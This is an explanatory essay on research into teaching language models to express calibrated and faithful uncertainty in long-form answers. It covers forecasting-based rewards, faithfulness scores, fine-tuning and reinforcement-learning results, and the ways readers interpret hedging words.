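Most chatbot answers are paragraphs with several claims, and one confidence score at the end can't cover them all. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) reward the text for how well it helps a reader answer a question. The reader sees a paragraph, then assigns probabilities to possible answers. The reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer. If the paragraph leads the reader to put 75% on the true answer, the reward is −0.29, and at 5% it is −3.0. The logarithm is safe here because the score depends on the true answer, so the model gains nothing by promoting a false one.

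Human readers would be too slow for training, so the researchers used two language models. One extracts the possible answers from the paragraph, and the other assigns each a probability.

Before using the reward, the researchers taught Llama 2 7B to express doubt. They sampled many paragraphs on the same topic and had Claude 2 combine them into one summary that expressed more confidence in claims that appeared more often. They then trained Llama to imitate these summaries. When asked which classic book has a boy hiding in a barrel of apples, the finished model gives *Treasure Island* a 75% chance and *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15%.

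The table compares this model with one that Band and colleagues rewarded only for factual correctness. The readers were humans in the first row and language models in the other rows.

| Test | Accuracy: factual reward | Accuracy: forecasting reward | Calibration error: factual reward | Calibration error: forecasting reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.6% | 60.1% | 0.404 | 0.116 |
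| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 38.0% | 38.9% | 0.620 | 0.342 |
| Biographies, claim by claim | 39.9% | 46.8% | 0.601 | 0.266 |

Most of the large improvement came before the reward was applied. After imitating the summaries, the model had a calibration error of 0.163 with human readers, and the reward lowered it to 0.116. On BioASQ the error went from 0.389 to 0.342. The instructions to readers also put plain text at a disadvantage. Readers had to ignore what they already knew, so they apparently treated every unhedged answer as certain, and the error of 0.404 for plain text equals the share of wrong answers.

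The biomedical result is less reassuring, because readers who trusted the model would still have been far too confident. In one printed example, about which proteins a particular cell-signalling process requires, the model gave 70% to a wrong answer and 10% to the right one.

The model's paragraphs also contain a lot of padding. The *Treasure Island* answer hedges about which book it is, then expresses certainty that the tale is beloved by generations of readers. Each reward depends on the answer to one question, so training does little to directly correct hedges in parts of the paragraph that don't bear on that question. Band and colleagues attribute part of the model's higher accuracy on biographies to less precise claims, which are easier to get right.

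### Hedges that match the model's own uncertainty

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, compare hedges with the model's own consistency, which doesn't require a known answer. They ask the same question 20 more times and count how many of the new answers contradict the original. If eight do, internal confidence is 0.6. An AI judge then estimates decisiveness, the probability a reader would give the claim from its wording alone. The score is:

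faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

If a model's internal confidence is 0.6, a plain answer with a decisiveness of 1 scores 0.6, while a hedge that readers take to mean 60% would score 1. Needless hedges lower the score, as do missing ones.

Yona and colleagues weight all levels of internal confidence equally, so a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5. With ordinary prompts, the GPT and Gemini models they tested scored between 0.52 and 0.57, and none hedged. Asking for hedges raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, a question set that covers many obscure people and things. Even then, the hedges were only weakly related to the model's uncertainty.

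A model can be faithful without being calibrated. If it gives the same wrong date 21 times, stating that date without a hedge is perfectly faithful, so a reward for faithfulness alone would leave the error sounding certain.

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) fine-tunes models on answers with hedges chosen to match the model's uncertainty. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, use a reward instead. Their model states a numerical confidence for each sentence and gets a higher reward when the number matches its consistency. The reward also includes correctness and calibration, so this version needs known answers. The model then predicts how faithful its numbers are. Among answers with above-average faithfulness, training gives more weight to those with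 accurate predictions.

On a refined version of Yona's score, averaged over ten datasets, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.60 to 0.84 after training. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with prompts designed to help. Qwen3-8B reached 0.83 with the extra self-prediction step but only 0.51 without it, slightly worse than before training. For Llama, the step made the stated numbers match the model's consistency better, but made that consistency a poorer guide to whether the answers were right. The Brier score for how well consistency matched accuracy, where lower is better, was 0.26 with the step and 0.20 without it.

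Liu and colleagues have a second model turn the numbers into words afterwards, so the reward does not apply to the hedges themselves. They do this because reinforcement learning tends to settle on a few stock phrases and the faithfulness score doesn't penalise repetition. Llama's score after this rewriting was 0.82. People preferred the results to those of the earlier fine-tuning method at least 95% of the time on each of four qualities, including naturalness and helpfulness. Developers can also change the style of hedging without retraining the model.

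### Readers who disagree, and questions with no key

Any reward for verbal hedges depends on an assumption about what the words mean to readers. People take "possible" to mean 42% on average, but Ulmer and colleagues cite experiments in which the meaning shifted with the subject. Readers thought "possible" deafness was more likely than "possible" insomnia, although both conditions were equally common. A hedge calibrated for insomnia could therefore overstate the risk of a more serious condition.

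Under the squared reward, a hedge earns less when readers interpret it differently. Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right and the model hedges it with a phrase that half of readers take as 20% and half as 60%. The phrase is right on average, but each reader is off by 0.2, which lowers the expected reward from 0.16 to 0.12. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) accounts for this by assigning each hedge a spread of perceived confidence instead of a single value. It estimates that spread using language models, though, and real patients may read the phrases differently.

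Stating confidence as a number avoids some ambiguity but can sound absurd, as in Kalai and colleagues' example, "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th." They also acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are too few categories. Their framework counts a biography with one false date as an error, just like one that is false throughout.

Advice is harder still to score, because a question like "Should I see a doctor about this cough?" has no answer key. The approach of Band and colleagues partly avoids this problem, since the paragraph needs only to help someone answer a later factual question, such as whether the cough turned out to be pneumonia. They used quiz questions because rewards from real decisions are difficult to obtain. In medicine, people who see a doctor are also more likely to get a diagnosis, so a chatbot that told someone to stay at home might never receive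 the result that showed it was wrong.
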